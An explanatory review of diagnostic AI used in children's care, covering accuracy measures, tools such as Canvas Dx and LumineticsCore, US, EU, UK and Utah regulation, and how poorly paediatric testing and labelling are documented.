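# Limited-purpose diagnostic AI in children's care: uncertainty, handover to clinicians and the limits of scope

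## Limited-purpose diagnostic software and what is different about children

Limited-purpose diagnostic software helps clinicians find or rule out one condition, or a small group of conditions, in a defined group of patients. Its maker states the intended use, meaning the task, the kind of user and the patients it is for, and a regulator authorises the product for that use. One such program only checks photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease. General chatbots, which parents and clinicians also consult about sick children, have no such limits.

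The inputs include images, laboratory values, heart rate and temperature, questionnaire answers and video. The output is usually short, such as a category (disease present or absent), a score, a probability, or a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings, which clinicians call a differential diagnosis.

Canvas Dx, made by the US company Cognoa, helps clinicians diagnose autism in children aged 18 to 72 months whose development worries a parent, caregiver or clinician. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first authorised it in 2021. According to FDA (2025), a machine-learning algorithm combines a caregiver's questionnaire, an analysis of videos of the child and a questionnaire that the clinician fills in. The result is positive for autism, negative or indeterminate.

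### Aids and software that decides alone

A diagnostic aid provides one piece of evidence among several. When FDA (2022) created the device class that includes Canvas Dx, it called the class a "diagnosis aid", and the 2025 clearance describes the product as an adjunct to the diagnostic process. A paediatrician who receives a positive result still takes the history, observes the child and decides whether the child meets the criteria for autism.

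LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, diagnoses diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs taken by a camera operator, with no doctor reading the images. The American College of Physicians' *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) gives the two possible results. Either the software has detected more than mild disease and the patient should see an eye professional, or it has not and the patient should return for screening in 12 months. Each result includes the next step, which Canvas Dx leaves to the clinician.

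*CPT Appendix S*, the American Medical Association's taxonomy for the codes that describe medical services, which a panel revised in May 2026, divides software more finely, into three categories. Assistive software presents clinically relevant data without deriving a score or category from them. Augmentative software derives one, such as a risk score, but draws no independent conclusion. Autonomous software interprets the data itself, at one of three levels. At the first, a physician must still accept or reject its recommendation. At the second, a physician has a chance to stop the action before it happens. At the third, actions start automatically and a physician oversees them.

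The AMA classifies software by the role its output plays in care as well as by the output itself, so the wording of a result is not enough to show which kind of software produced it. Canvas Dx is a diagnostic aid, even though "Positive for autism" reads like a diagnosis. The role also depends partly on how clinicians use the result. If a busy clinician accepts every result without looking further, the aid is in practice making the diagnosis alone.

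### Measures of accuracy

Four numbers describe how often a test is right. Suppose a clinic tests 200 children for a condition that 50 of them have.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Negative result | 5 | 135 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of children with the condition whom the test flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of children without the condition whom the test clears, here 135 of 150, also 90%. Both calculations require knowing whether each child has the condition, but the family and the doctor have only a test result and want to know how likely it is to be correct. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, here 45 of 60, or 75%. The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, here 135 of 140,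 or 96%.

A test's predictive values change with the share of tested children who have the condition, even if the test itself stays the same. In a specialist clinic where 100 of 200 children have the condition, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has positive and negative predictive values of 90%. If the same test is given to 1,000 children from the general population, 20 of whom have the condition, it correctly flags 18 children and wrongly flags 98, so only about 16% of positive results are correct. *Digital Mental Health*, a 2026 review of psychiatric software, notes that the predictive values of Canvas Dx also depend on how many of the tested children have the condition.

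Evaluating a tool that can withhold a result also requires its determinate rate, which is the share of patients who get a positive or negative result. The usual four measures cover only those patients. If the invented test had withheld its result from another 100 children, every percentage in the example would be the same, even though a third of the families would have received no answer.

### What a tool may do, what it was tested on, and what it does well

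The purposes for which a diagnostic tool is authorised, the patients in whom it has been studied and the clinics in which it performs well often don't match. Authorisation determines the purposes for which the maker may market the tool, and the enrolment rules of its studies determine the patients in whom its accuracy has been measured. How well it performs in a given clinic depends on that clinic's patients, staff and equipment, and on what the clinicians could already do without it.

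The FDA authorised Canvas Dx for a broader group of children than the main study tested. The FDA decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid Validation Study*, lists the children whom the study excluded, including those with epilepsy, deafness, blindness, an unusually small head, or genetic conditions such as fragile X syndrome. The study also required functional English at home. A four-year-old with epilepsy and delayed speech fits the age range and the developmental concern in the indications for use, but no child in the study had that history. The summary includes a warning that the device "may give unreliable results" in patients with the excluded conditions. These exclusions matter because epilepsy and fragile X often accompany developmental problems, so paediatricians will meet such children when someone has raised a concern.

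LumineticsCore has the opposite mismatch. Digital Diagnostics' product page, *LumineticsCore*, gives the intended patients as adults aged 22 or older. But in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) tested it in 164 patients aged 8 to 21. All 81 participants assigned to the software completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye-care provider in the usual way.

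The software's accuracy was less impressive than its uptake. Wolf and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91% in adults, against 85.7% and 79.3% in their own earlier study of young people. The lower specificity means that about 21 of every 100 young people without the disease get a false alarm, compared with 9 of every 100 adults. In the trial, the software flagged 25 of the 81. A retina specialist who reviewed the images found no missed cases and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 alarms were false. That rate may be acceptable for a screening exam whose positive result leads only to a specialist visit. But the same figures imply only about ten true cases, too few to show that the software rarely misses disease in young people.

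Some clinics already use diagnostic software for patients outside its authorised age range. *An Integral Part of Management*, from Cincinnati Children's, describes how the hospital began with a research protocol in October 2022 and moved to clinical use in November 2023. Ophthalmologists at first reread every image and stopped after hundreds of successful results. The hospital thus relies on its own checks for these patients, but its account doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity that outsiders would need to judge those checks.

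A tool used within its authorisation can also perform differently from one place to another. Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu (2026), in *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*, followed 28 children who used Canvas Dx at a specialist clinic in Washington. Specialists diagnosed autism in 68% of them, compared with 29% in the main validation study. Four of the five negative results were correct, giving a negative predictive value of 80%, compared with 98% in the validation study. A lower value is expected when more of the children have autism, but five results can establish very little, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 96%. The specialists also knew the software's result when they made their diagnoses, which could have inflated the agreement between the two.

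One clinician in that study said that Canvas Dx had confirmed a clinical impression without necessarily changing the decision, and suggested that less specialised colleagues might gain more from it. Even an accurate tool can add little where clinicians already have the expertise. The published figures may also not apply to later versions of the product, because the 2025 clearance lets Cognoa retrain the algorithm and adjust its thresholds under an agreed plan.

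### Why children strain these limits

The first difficulty is that a healthy child's measurements change with age. *Pediatric Vital Sign Distribution Derived From a Multi-Centered Emergency Department Database* reports a median heart rate of 153 beats a minute for babies under one month. *Heart rate and respiratory rate in predicting risk of serious bacterial infection*, a study of feverish children, reports a median of 115 for those aged 5 to 10 once their temperature had come down. A rate of 150 is therefore ordinary in a newborn but high in a schoolchild. SPS's *National paediatric early warning system (PEWS) observation and escalation charts* explains that England's early warning system for children in hospital uses four charts for different age ranges.

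Even with age taken into account, the choice of cut-off greatly affects how many children are classed as having a fast heart rate. The study of feverish children applied two sets of limits to the same heart rates, taken after the fever had eased. Under thresholds from a standard life-support course, 30% of the children had a fast heart rate, compared with 13% under charts that also adjusted for temperature. The rate of alarms from diagnostic software will therefore depend on which definition it uses.

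Anatomy changes as well, and an algorithm trained on adults can mistake a child's normal proportions for disease. Children's hearts are larger relative to the chest than adults' hearts are. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025, *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*) trained models on four collections of mainly adult chest X-rays to recognise an enlarged heart, then ran them on X-rays of healthy children up to the age of 10. The younger the child, the more often the models wrongly reported an enlarged heart. Correcting for differences in image contrast did not remove the error. The pattern held for all four collections, so a flaw in one of them cannot explain it.

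Training and testing on children is the obvious remedy, but the data are scarce. The same group's later review covered 203 public imaging datasets, according to AuntMinnie's *Children 'almost invisible' in public imaging datasets*. Where ages were available, children made up 1.2% of patients (6,026 of 512,608), according to *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026). That page compares this with children's 22% share of the US population, which overstates the gap because children have fewer scans than adults. A better comparison is with children's share of imaging examinations, which Erdman and colleagues put at 4% in seven US healthcare systems. By that measure, children are still under-represented by a factor of about three.

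Many childhood diseases are uncommon, which makes the shortage worse. AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* describes the resulting datasets as small and scattered across institutions, age groups and imaging protocols. A hospital may need years to collect enough cases for a test, and by then its scanners or the software may have changed. Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the label*, by specialists in paediatric devices, points to further obstacles, including a small market, ethical limits on trials and longer regulatory review. Few AI devices are labelled for children, and clinicians often use adult products instead.

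Software developed for adults can err in either direction when used on children. Baylor College of Medicine cites an adult-developed algorithm for thyroid nodules whose specificity in children was 36%, so it wrongly flagged nearly two-thirds of those without disease. AuntMinnieEurope reports an adult-trained system for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays whose sensitivity in children fell as low as 19%, so at worst it missed about four in five of those with the disease. Because the direction of error varies between tools, a clinician cannot correct for it simply by trusting adult software a little less.

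A young child cannot give a medical history, so the quality of the input depends on what someone else has noticed and how they describe it. In Canvas Dx, the caregiver answers one of the questionnaires and records the home videos. Caregivers can know things that a short consultation will not reveal, but they can also miss danger, and a questionnaire records both kinds of account in the same format. *Developing a Tool to Support Communication of Parental Concerns* notes that when a child in hospital deteriorates, parents often say they had felt the illness was more serious than staff understood, though hindsight may sharpen such memories. *The role of healthcare providers and caregivers in monitoring critically ill children*, a study from Malawi, cautions that people with little medical knowledge may be slow to report breathing trouble or convulsions.

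Mistakes can also harm a child more than they would an adult, because the child is still developing. Harvard Health's *FDA approves new autism diagnostic aid* reports that intensive help for autism works better if it starts early in development. A missed diagnosis can use up part of that early period. When it announced the authorisation in 2021, the FDA warned that a wrong diagnosis could delay the right treatment and lead to treatment unsuited to the child.

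### Abstention, deferral and escalation

Diagnostic software should be able to abstain, meaning withhold a result, when it cannot classify a child reliably. Canvas Dx does this by returning "indeterminate" when its algorithm cannot make a highly predictive determination (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025, *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*).

Deferral means passing the decision to a specified kind of person. For example, a family doctor who receives an indeterminate result might refer the child to a developmental paediatrician. This requires a person with the right skills and an available appointment, and the software can't create either. At the Washington clinic in Resnik and colleagues' study, the wait for an autism evaluation exceeded 12 months.

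Escalation sends a patient to urgent human care because of possible danger, whether or not anyone has made a diagnosis. For example, staff using NHS England's *PEWS observation and escalation chart 1 4 years* (2023) score a child's vital signs, but the chart calls for a clinical review regardless of the score if a carer's words suggest that the child needs one.

Any of these can occur without the others. Digital Diagnostics advises people with blurred vision or other signs of sight loss to see an eye doctor right away, and that applies even to a patient with a confident negative result from LumineticsCore. An indeterminate autism result for a calm, healthy toddler calls for deferral but not an emergency visit. If the tool abstains and nobody arranges the referral, the child waits. FDA counted the absence of a result, along with false positives and false negatives, among the ways the device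 could delay a diagnosis.

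## What the law permits a diagnostic tool to do

In the United States, the uses for which a company may sell a diagnostic product depend on the company's intent. Federal regulations define intended use as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for labelling the product, which officials can infer from its labels, advertisements, sales talk and design. The FDA authorises only the stated use, so a company that sells retinal software for adults must normally submit new evidence before marketing it for children.

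Clinicians have more freedom because they can use an authorised product off-label, meaning for a purpose or a patient outside its authorisation. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US law on drugs and devices, bars FDA from interfering when practitioners prescribe or administer a legally marketed device to their own patients, whatever the condition. This covers Cincinnati Children's use of adult retinal software in younger patients. The software doesn't gain a new intended use just because its maker knows about this, but FDA could treat advertising to children's clinics as evidence of one.

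Off-label use leaves the judgement to a clinician, who may have little information to base it on. A doctor who gives a child an adult drug can lower the dose and watch for side effects. But retinal software has the same two possible results for a 12-year-old as for a 50-year-old, and neither shows that the false-alarm rate is more than twice as high for the child.

### When software for clinicians is exempt

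These rules apply only to software that counts as a medical device, and some diagnostic software does not. Congress created an exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. FDA explains how it reads that exemption in guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 29 January to replace a version dated 6 January. The later version made one minor correction. The substantive changes, compared with the guidance of 2022, came on 6 January. The guidance doesn't bind anyone, although the statute does. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

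1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
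4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

The criteria on data distinguish medical information from patterns and medical images. One laboratory blood glucose result is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Vital signs from separate clinic visits are usually not a pattern, whereas hourly heart rates and oxygen levels are. FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. A picture taken for a non-medical purpose becomes a medical image if software analyses it for a medical one, so a parent's phone photograph of a rash would count. A radiologist's written report is medical information but the X-ray it describes is not, so exempt software can use a finding that a person has taken from an image but can't analyse the image itself.

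FDA advises makers to state the intended patients, the inputs and how the algorithm works, so that a clinician can review its recommendations. They should also describe the data and the validation results, including any groups in which the software is untested or its performance varies widely. The output should identify missing or unexpected data. In one of FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics. FDA still treats it as a device because the maker doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the data or the variables that drove each recommendation.

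By the same reasoning, a paediatrician would need to know whether the training and test data included children of the patient's age. FDA does not review exempt software before it goes on sale, so the exemption is not evidence that a tool works in children, and the paediatrician may be the first person outside the company to ask about this.

### Software for parents

Congress limited the exemption to software for health care professionals. FDA defines these as people licensed, registered or certified to provide health care, which includes doctors, nurses, pharmacists and social workers. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. A program that suggests three explanations for a child's stomach pain could be exempt when a family doctor uses it and a device when the maker offers it to parents, even if the output is identical. The distinction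 is sound because the exemption depends on a user who can check the reasoning.

However, FDA has other policies under which it chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk software devices. Earlier drafts of its decision-support guidance proposed the same approach for certain consumer tools, but the law firm Covington points out that neither the 2022 nor the 2026 version includes it. Covington also notes that the 2026 guidance contains no new policy on health chatbots or symptom checkers.

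General chatbots are even harder to classify, because their makers offer them for almost any purpose and don't need to claim they diagnose anything. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A parent who asks a chatbot about a feverish toddler is therefore using something the FDA has not authorised for diagnosis.

### Lists, images, spinal fluid and alarms

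FDA works through dozens of examples in the guidance. The table applies its reading to the cases most relevant to children's care.

| Software | Position under the guidance | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, for a clinician | Exempt, if the clinician can review its basis | Uses medical information and offers options |
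| Ranked list of diagnoses from an image | Device | Analyses an image |
| Diagnosis of meningitis in children from spinal-fluid spectroscopy | Device | Analyses a signal and gives a specific diagnosis |
| Sepsis alarm based on the patient's record | Device | Gives a specific, urgent output |
| Any of these for a parent | Device | The user is not a professional |

Suppose a doctor enters a six-year-old's tiredness, slow growth and low iron level, and the program lists coeliac disease, a diet low in iron and inflammatory bowel disease as possible causes. The program has used ordinary medical information to give a professional several options. The case isn't urgent, so the doctor has time to see why each condition is on the list and to disagree with the order.

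If the program instead ranks possible diagnoses from a photograph of the child's skin, it is a device. In this example, FDA objects only to the kind of data the program uses, not to the ranking. A maker therefore can't avoid regulation by presenting an image-based diagnosis as a list of possibilities.

FDA's only example about children is software that diagnoses tuberculous or viral meningitis from spectroscopy data, which record how spinal fluid interacts with light. A program that used the laboratory's reported cell count, glucose and protein would meet the criteria on data, and it could offer a list of possible diagnoses instead of one. It would probably still be a device, because suspected meningitis needs urgent treatment and FDA does not accept that a clinician has time to review the software's reasoning in an emergency.

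A sepsis alarm shows the effect of urgency more clearly, since it can use only ordinary information from the patient's record. FDA's reasoning relies on automation bias, people's tendency to follow an automated system's errors or to miss what it does not flag. The agency holds that this bias grows when a decision is urgent, because the clinician has less time to consider anything else.

The law gives companies that build tools for children's clinics a reason not to add some safety features. If a company adds a sepsis alarm to an exempt differential-diagnosis program, it takes on a device maker's duties. The list of possible diagnoses can remain exempt, because FDA assesses a product's functions separately, but a small company may decide to leave the alarm out anyway. Still, an unreliable alarm can miss a dying child or overwhelm staff with false warnings, which is a good reason to test it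 before sale.

### When one diagnosis is enough

In its 2022 guidance, FDA read "recommendations" to mean that exempt software should offer a list of options. Covington says this seemed to require developers to include alternatives even when only one option made clinical sense. FDA now tolerates a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

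FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that such software still fails the criterion on recommendations, but the agency doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements. This policy, called enforcement discretion, gives a company less security than a statutory exemption, because FDA can withdraw the policy without any action by Congress.

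One of FDA's examples is close to the coeliac case. Software may give a clinician a single diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values when the alternatives are "highly improbable", as long as the clinician is expected to review, revise and finalise it. FDA is not as lenient if the software establishes a definitive diagnosis from images, waveforms or other signals, or if the decision is urgent. For example, a program that recommends one care pathway for chronic back pain qualifies, but one that does so for acute back pain after an injury does not.

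Covington mainly objects that FDA does not define how a developer should decide that only one recommendation is "clinically appropriate". The phrase "highly improbable" helps a little, but FDA attaches no number to it, and probability may be the wrong measure. A toddler with a barking cough most likely has croup. An inhaled object or a bacterial infection of the windpipe is much less likely, but a doctor needs to consider both because they can be fatal. A developer could claim to follow the guidance by showing only croup, based on probability alone, or by showing all three after also weighing the harm of a missed diagnosis.

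A single numerical threshold would not solve this, because the acceptable risk of missing a cold differs from that of missing a blocked airway. But FDA could have required developers to keep dangerous alternative diagnoses on the list. Currently, developers are the first to decide whether their own software qualifies. Covington makes a similar complaint about "time critical", which FDA also leaves undefined.

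### European and British rules

Unlike US law, EU device law does not exempt software because a clinician can check its reasoning. Software that supplies information for diagnostic decisions generally falls into a risk class that requires assessment by an outside body. That requirement also makes the software high-risk under the EU's AI Act of 2024, so the differential-diagnosis program that is exempt from regulation in the United States would be subject to both laws in the EU.

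Article 13 of the Act, on transparency, requires the maker to supply instructions covering the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include its performance for specific groups of people. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that people can oversee it. They should be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

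Article 9, on risk management, requires makers to consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. It doesn't set a minimum number of children to include in tests. A maker that restricts its product to adults could perhaps satisfy the article with little work on children.

Hospitals must also take steps to use high-risk systems according to their instructions. This seems to leave less room for off-label use than US law does. A European hospital that wanted to use adult retinal software on 12-year-olds would have to reconcile that with instructions that exclude them and with national law on medical practice.

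These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. The duties could change again before 2028, because a separate European Commission proposal of December 2025 would leave most of the requirements for medical AI to device law.

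Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Software that its maker intends for diagnosis falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. Some of this software is in the lowest risk class, where makers declare their own compliance, but the MHRA plans to move much of it to higher classes. In September 2025 the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

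Britain is still developing its policy on generative AI. At an industry conference in Boston in October 2026, US and UK officials discussed their efforts to build more suitable frameworks for regulating it, according to *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*, a report by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

### Permission in stages

Utah has tried a different approach, in which an AI system gains independence as doctors check its work. The state can temporarily suspend some of its rules for a company. In October 2026 it did so for Nolla Health, whose AI may issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The software must first judge that the patient's spots are acne, and it may then choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

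*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it has made them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. Once the first stage ends, physicians can find a bad prescription only after it has reached the patient. This may be acceptable for mild creams, and the short list of drugs does much to limit the harm.

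The number of patients reviewed limits what the reviews can establish. If physicians find no dangerous error among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, using a standard 95% confidence limit. After 500 patients without one, the limit falls to 0.6%. But if only 50 of those 500 were teenagers, the limit for teenagers would be about 6%. A tool can therefore meet a milestone set for all patients while there is still little evidence about young ones.

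Acne is common in adolescence, so it matters whether the pilot admits minors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) permits only the service set out in Nolla's proposal, so whether a 15-year-old is eligible depends on that proposal. In *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Department of Commerce asks applicants which vulnerable groups, including minors, can use their product. The state has included adolescents before. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes an earlier agreement for a mental-health app that schools can offer to teenagers.

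The Nolla agreement lasts 12 months from launch. The company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, and it may not suggest that the state endorses the product. Federal law continues to apply, so the software may still need FDA authorisation despite Utah's permission.

An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Because each class is counted separately, a good record with one kind of medicine does not reduce the initial checks on another. The same method could work for age groups, with physicians checking a separate set of adolescent cases before the AI treats adolescents without prior approval.

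Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot in April 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the board's letter, according to the state's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the department defends such pilots as a way to gather evidence on whether a rule needs changing. That evidence will be more useful if the state publishes the errors along with the number of prescriptions, and separates the results by age.

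### Licensing AI like a clinician

Doctors pass examinations before they work under supervision, and several proposals would treat AI similarly. In August 2026, the FDA opened a consultation on the idea with *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) describes a model based on medical training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

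The process would begin with a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases that serves as a board examination. DHInsights lists its five subjects as clinical knowledge, analytic ability, safety behaviour, communication and generalisability, meaning performance across different populations. To pass, a tool would have to recognise safety problems and refer them to a human. The maker would then confirm the results in clinical conditions, for example through shadow deployment, in which the software runs alongside normal care but nobody acts on its output.

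FDA would require more evidence for riskier software, judging risk by both how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency is considering whether software for patients carries more risk, because patients may be less able to judge an output. FDA also recognises that a tool for escalating care can do harm by escalating too little or too much. For example, a tool that assesses feverish babies could miss sepsis or send thousands of families to hospital unnecessarily.

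Lenz doubts that the new vocabulary adds much, since benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially describe the verification and validation that device makers already carry out. She also argues that FDA has skipped the more basic question of how a maker should set the pass mark for a product whose outputs vary. FDA also leaves open whom to compare the product with, suggesting either a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). For a sick child, the median family doctor and the median emergency paediatrician would set quite different standards.

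The comparison with doctors is weakest for children. A doctor's licence covers patients of all ages because medical training does too, and a doctor who lacks the expertise to treat a child can usually recognise this and refer the child. Passing an examination made up mainly of adult cases does not show that software works in children or can recognise when it doesn't. The adult-trained tuberculosis system that did so badly in children could easily have passed an adult test. FDA's inclusion of generalisability would address this only if the examination contained enough children in each age group, and such cases are scarce.

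Software can also change after it passes testing. Many generative products run on another company's model, which that company may update at any time, leaving clinics with a version that was never tested. FDA is considering repeating benchmark tests and reviewing sampled cases. It could also agree to some changes in advance, as it has with Canvas Dx.

The most important idea in the consultation is that FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This could bring useful tools to patients sooner, but monitoring would be slow to reveal problems with childhood diseases that a clinic sees once or twice a year, and children would be at risk in the meantime. Lenz says FDA has offered this arrangement for other devices but, in her firm's experience, has been reluctant to go through with it.

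The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part measure of risk but warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write a separate law for AI that academic medical centres build and use themselves. He thinks regulators should oversee these systems, but not as commercial devices. Such a law would suit children's hospitals that develop tools from their own patients' data, although a model built in one hospital may perform worse in another.

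FDA has not proposed a rule, and it leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency does not say which generative tools count as devices. A licensing scheme would not cover a general chatbot that falls outside the definition of a device, even if many parents consult it. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years, because the main guidance on medical AI came years after FDA's first discussion paper on the subject in 2019.

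## Checking whether a child falls within a tool's tested population

An AI device is authorised for a stated group of patients, so a clinic should be able to look up whether that group includes five-year-olds before using the device on one. For most AI devices on the US market, the clinic can't find this out from the statement of indications. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, examined all 952 entries on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices as of November 2024. Four had no statement of indications, and 565 of the other 948 (59.6%) had one that didn't mention age.

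Only 42 of the 952 entries (4.4%) specified ages that included anyone from birth to 17, and 35 of those also covered adults. Five distinct devices were for children alone, and the first reached the market in 2020. Another 102 entries had a generic label such as "all ages". None of these 102 listed a registered clinical trial that would let an outsider check whether children had taken part. That proves little by itself, because only 27 of the 952 entries listed one, and a company can test image software on stored scans without registering a trial.

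### Two counts of devices for children

In an earlier count, *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024) found a much higher share, with 149 of 876 devices (17%) labeled for use in children. Erdman and colleagues cite the 17% figure, while Baylor College of Medicine cites 4.4%.

The all-ages labels explain most of the difference. Brewster and colleagues counted any device whose FDA documents explicitly mentioned use under 18, which would include devices labelled for all ages. Adding the 102 devices with generic labels to the 42 with specific ones gives 144, or 15.1%. The breakdown by specialty also supports this explanation.

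| Specialty | Specific child ages (2026 count) | All ages (2026 count) | Sum | Labelled for children (2024 count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 18 | 93 | 111 | 119 |
| Cardiovascular | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Neurology | 13 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Other | 7 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 42 | 102 | 144 | 149 |

Brewster and colleagues used a shorter list, which ended in March 2024, but found five more devices than Zapotoczny and colleagues. This is probably because Brewster's team consulted the FDA's approval documents more widely, whereas Zapotoczny's team took patients' ages only from the statement of indications.

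Neither figure counts the devices tested on children. Of the 149 devices in the 2024 count, 28 (19%) reported a validation dataset that included children. Validation data are the cases a maker uses to measure accuracy, not to develop the algorithm. Another 22 devices had validation data only from adults, although their labels covered children. For the other 99, the public documents didn't make clear whether the validation data included children. Even the 28 datasets with children may each have included only a few. Reporting gaps extend beyond age, and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found participants' demographic details for only 31 of 691 devices.

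### Why a label can leave out age

US rules on device labelling don't require an age. Drug labelling is stricter because laws passed by Congress in 2002 and 2003 led to requirements for information about children. In *Describing Inconsistencies in Pediatric Labeling of Medical Devices*, Zapotoczny, Snitman and colleagues (2025) examined 101 high-risk devices, mostly implants, laboratory tests and surgical equipment, that the FDA had reported to Congress as paediatric. Only 33 had any participant under 18 in their studies. For one device, the trial enrolled older adults who weighed at least 36 kg, but the FDA authorised a version for children aged 1 to 8 who weighed no more than 25 kg.

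The word "paediatric" is also a poor guide, because the FDA's device centre applies it to everyone under 22. This may be why the lower age limit for LumineticsCore, the retinal software, is 22. The FDA's drug centre applies the word only up to age 16, so a 19-year-old is an adult for medicines but a paediatric patient for devices. Of the 116 AI devices whose stated ages included people under 22, 74 were only for people aged 18 or older. A clinic should therefore check the lowest age on the label and ignore whether the device is classed as paediatric.

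*An FDA Guide on Indications for Use and Device Reporting* (2023), which FDA staff wrote with colleagues at Texas Children's and Duke, describes how imaging professionals can look up a device's indications and performance data and report a device that performs unexpectedly. If the public record doesn't include the ages of the patients the device was tested on, the clinic has to ask the manufacturer.

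### Adult-trained tools on children's scans

Some clinics will use an adult tool on children anyway. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies that ran such tools on children's scans without retraining the tools. All but two reported worse performance, and the tools performed worst on the youngest children, up to about the age of two.

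Tools that search a scan for small abnormalities lost the most accuracy in children. In one comparison of programs that detect lung nodules on CT scans, a deep-learning program found 95.5% of nodules in adults but 53.1% in children. An older program that used hand-designed features found 83.9% in adults and 68.4% in children. The children's nodules averaged 5.4 mm wide, compared with 11.0 mm in adults, which probably explains much of the loss. A hospital can't choose a tool for children by comparing adult results, because the deep-learning program found more nodules than the older one in adults but fewer in children.

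The thyroid software that wrongly flagged nearly two-thirds of patients without cancer looks less bad in the original paper. *Thyroid Nodules on Ultrasound in Children and Young Adults* (2022) tested a deep-learning algorithm on 139 patients, 56 of whom had cancer. The patients were up to 21 years old, with a median age of 17.5, so the 36% specificity describes adolescents and young adults far more than small children. In adults, the same algorithm had a specificity of only 52%, according to Laborie and colleagues. Youth therefore accounts for a drop of about 16 percentage points, and the remaining false alarms reflect a weakness the algorithm already had in adults.

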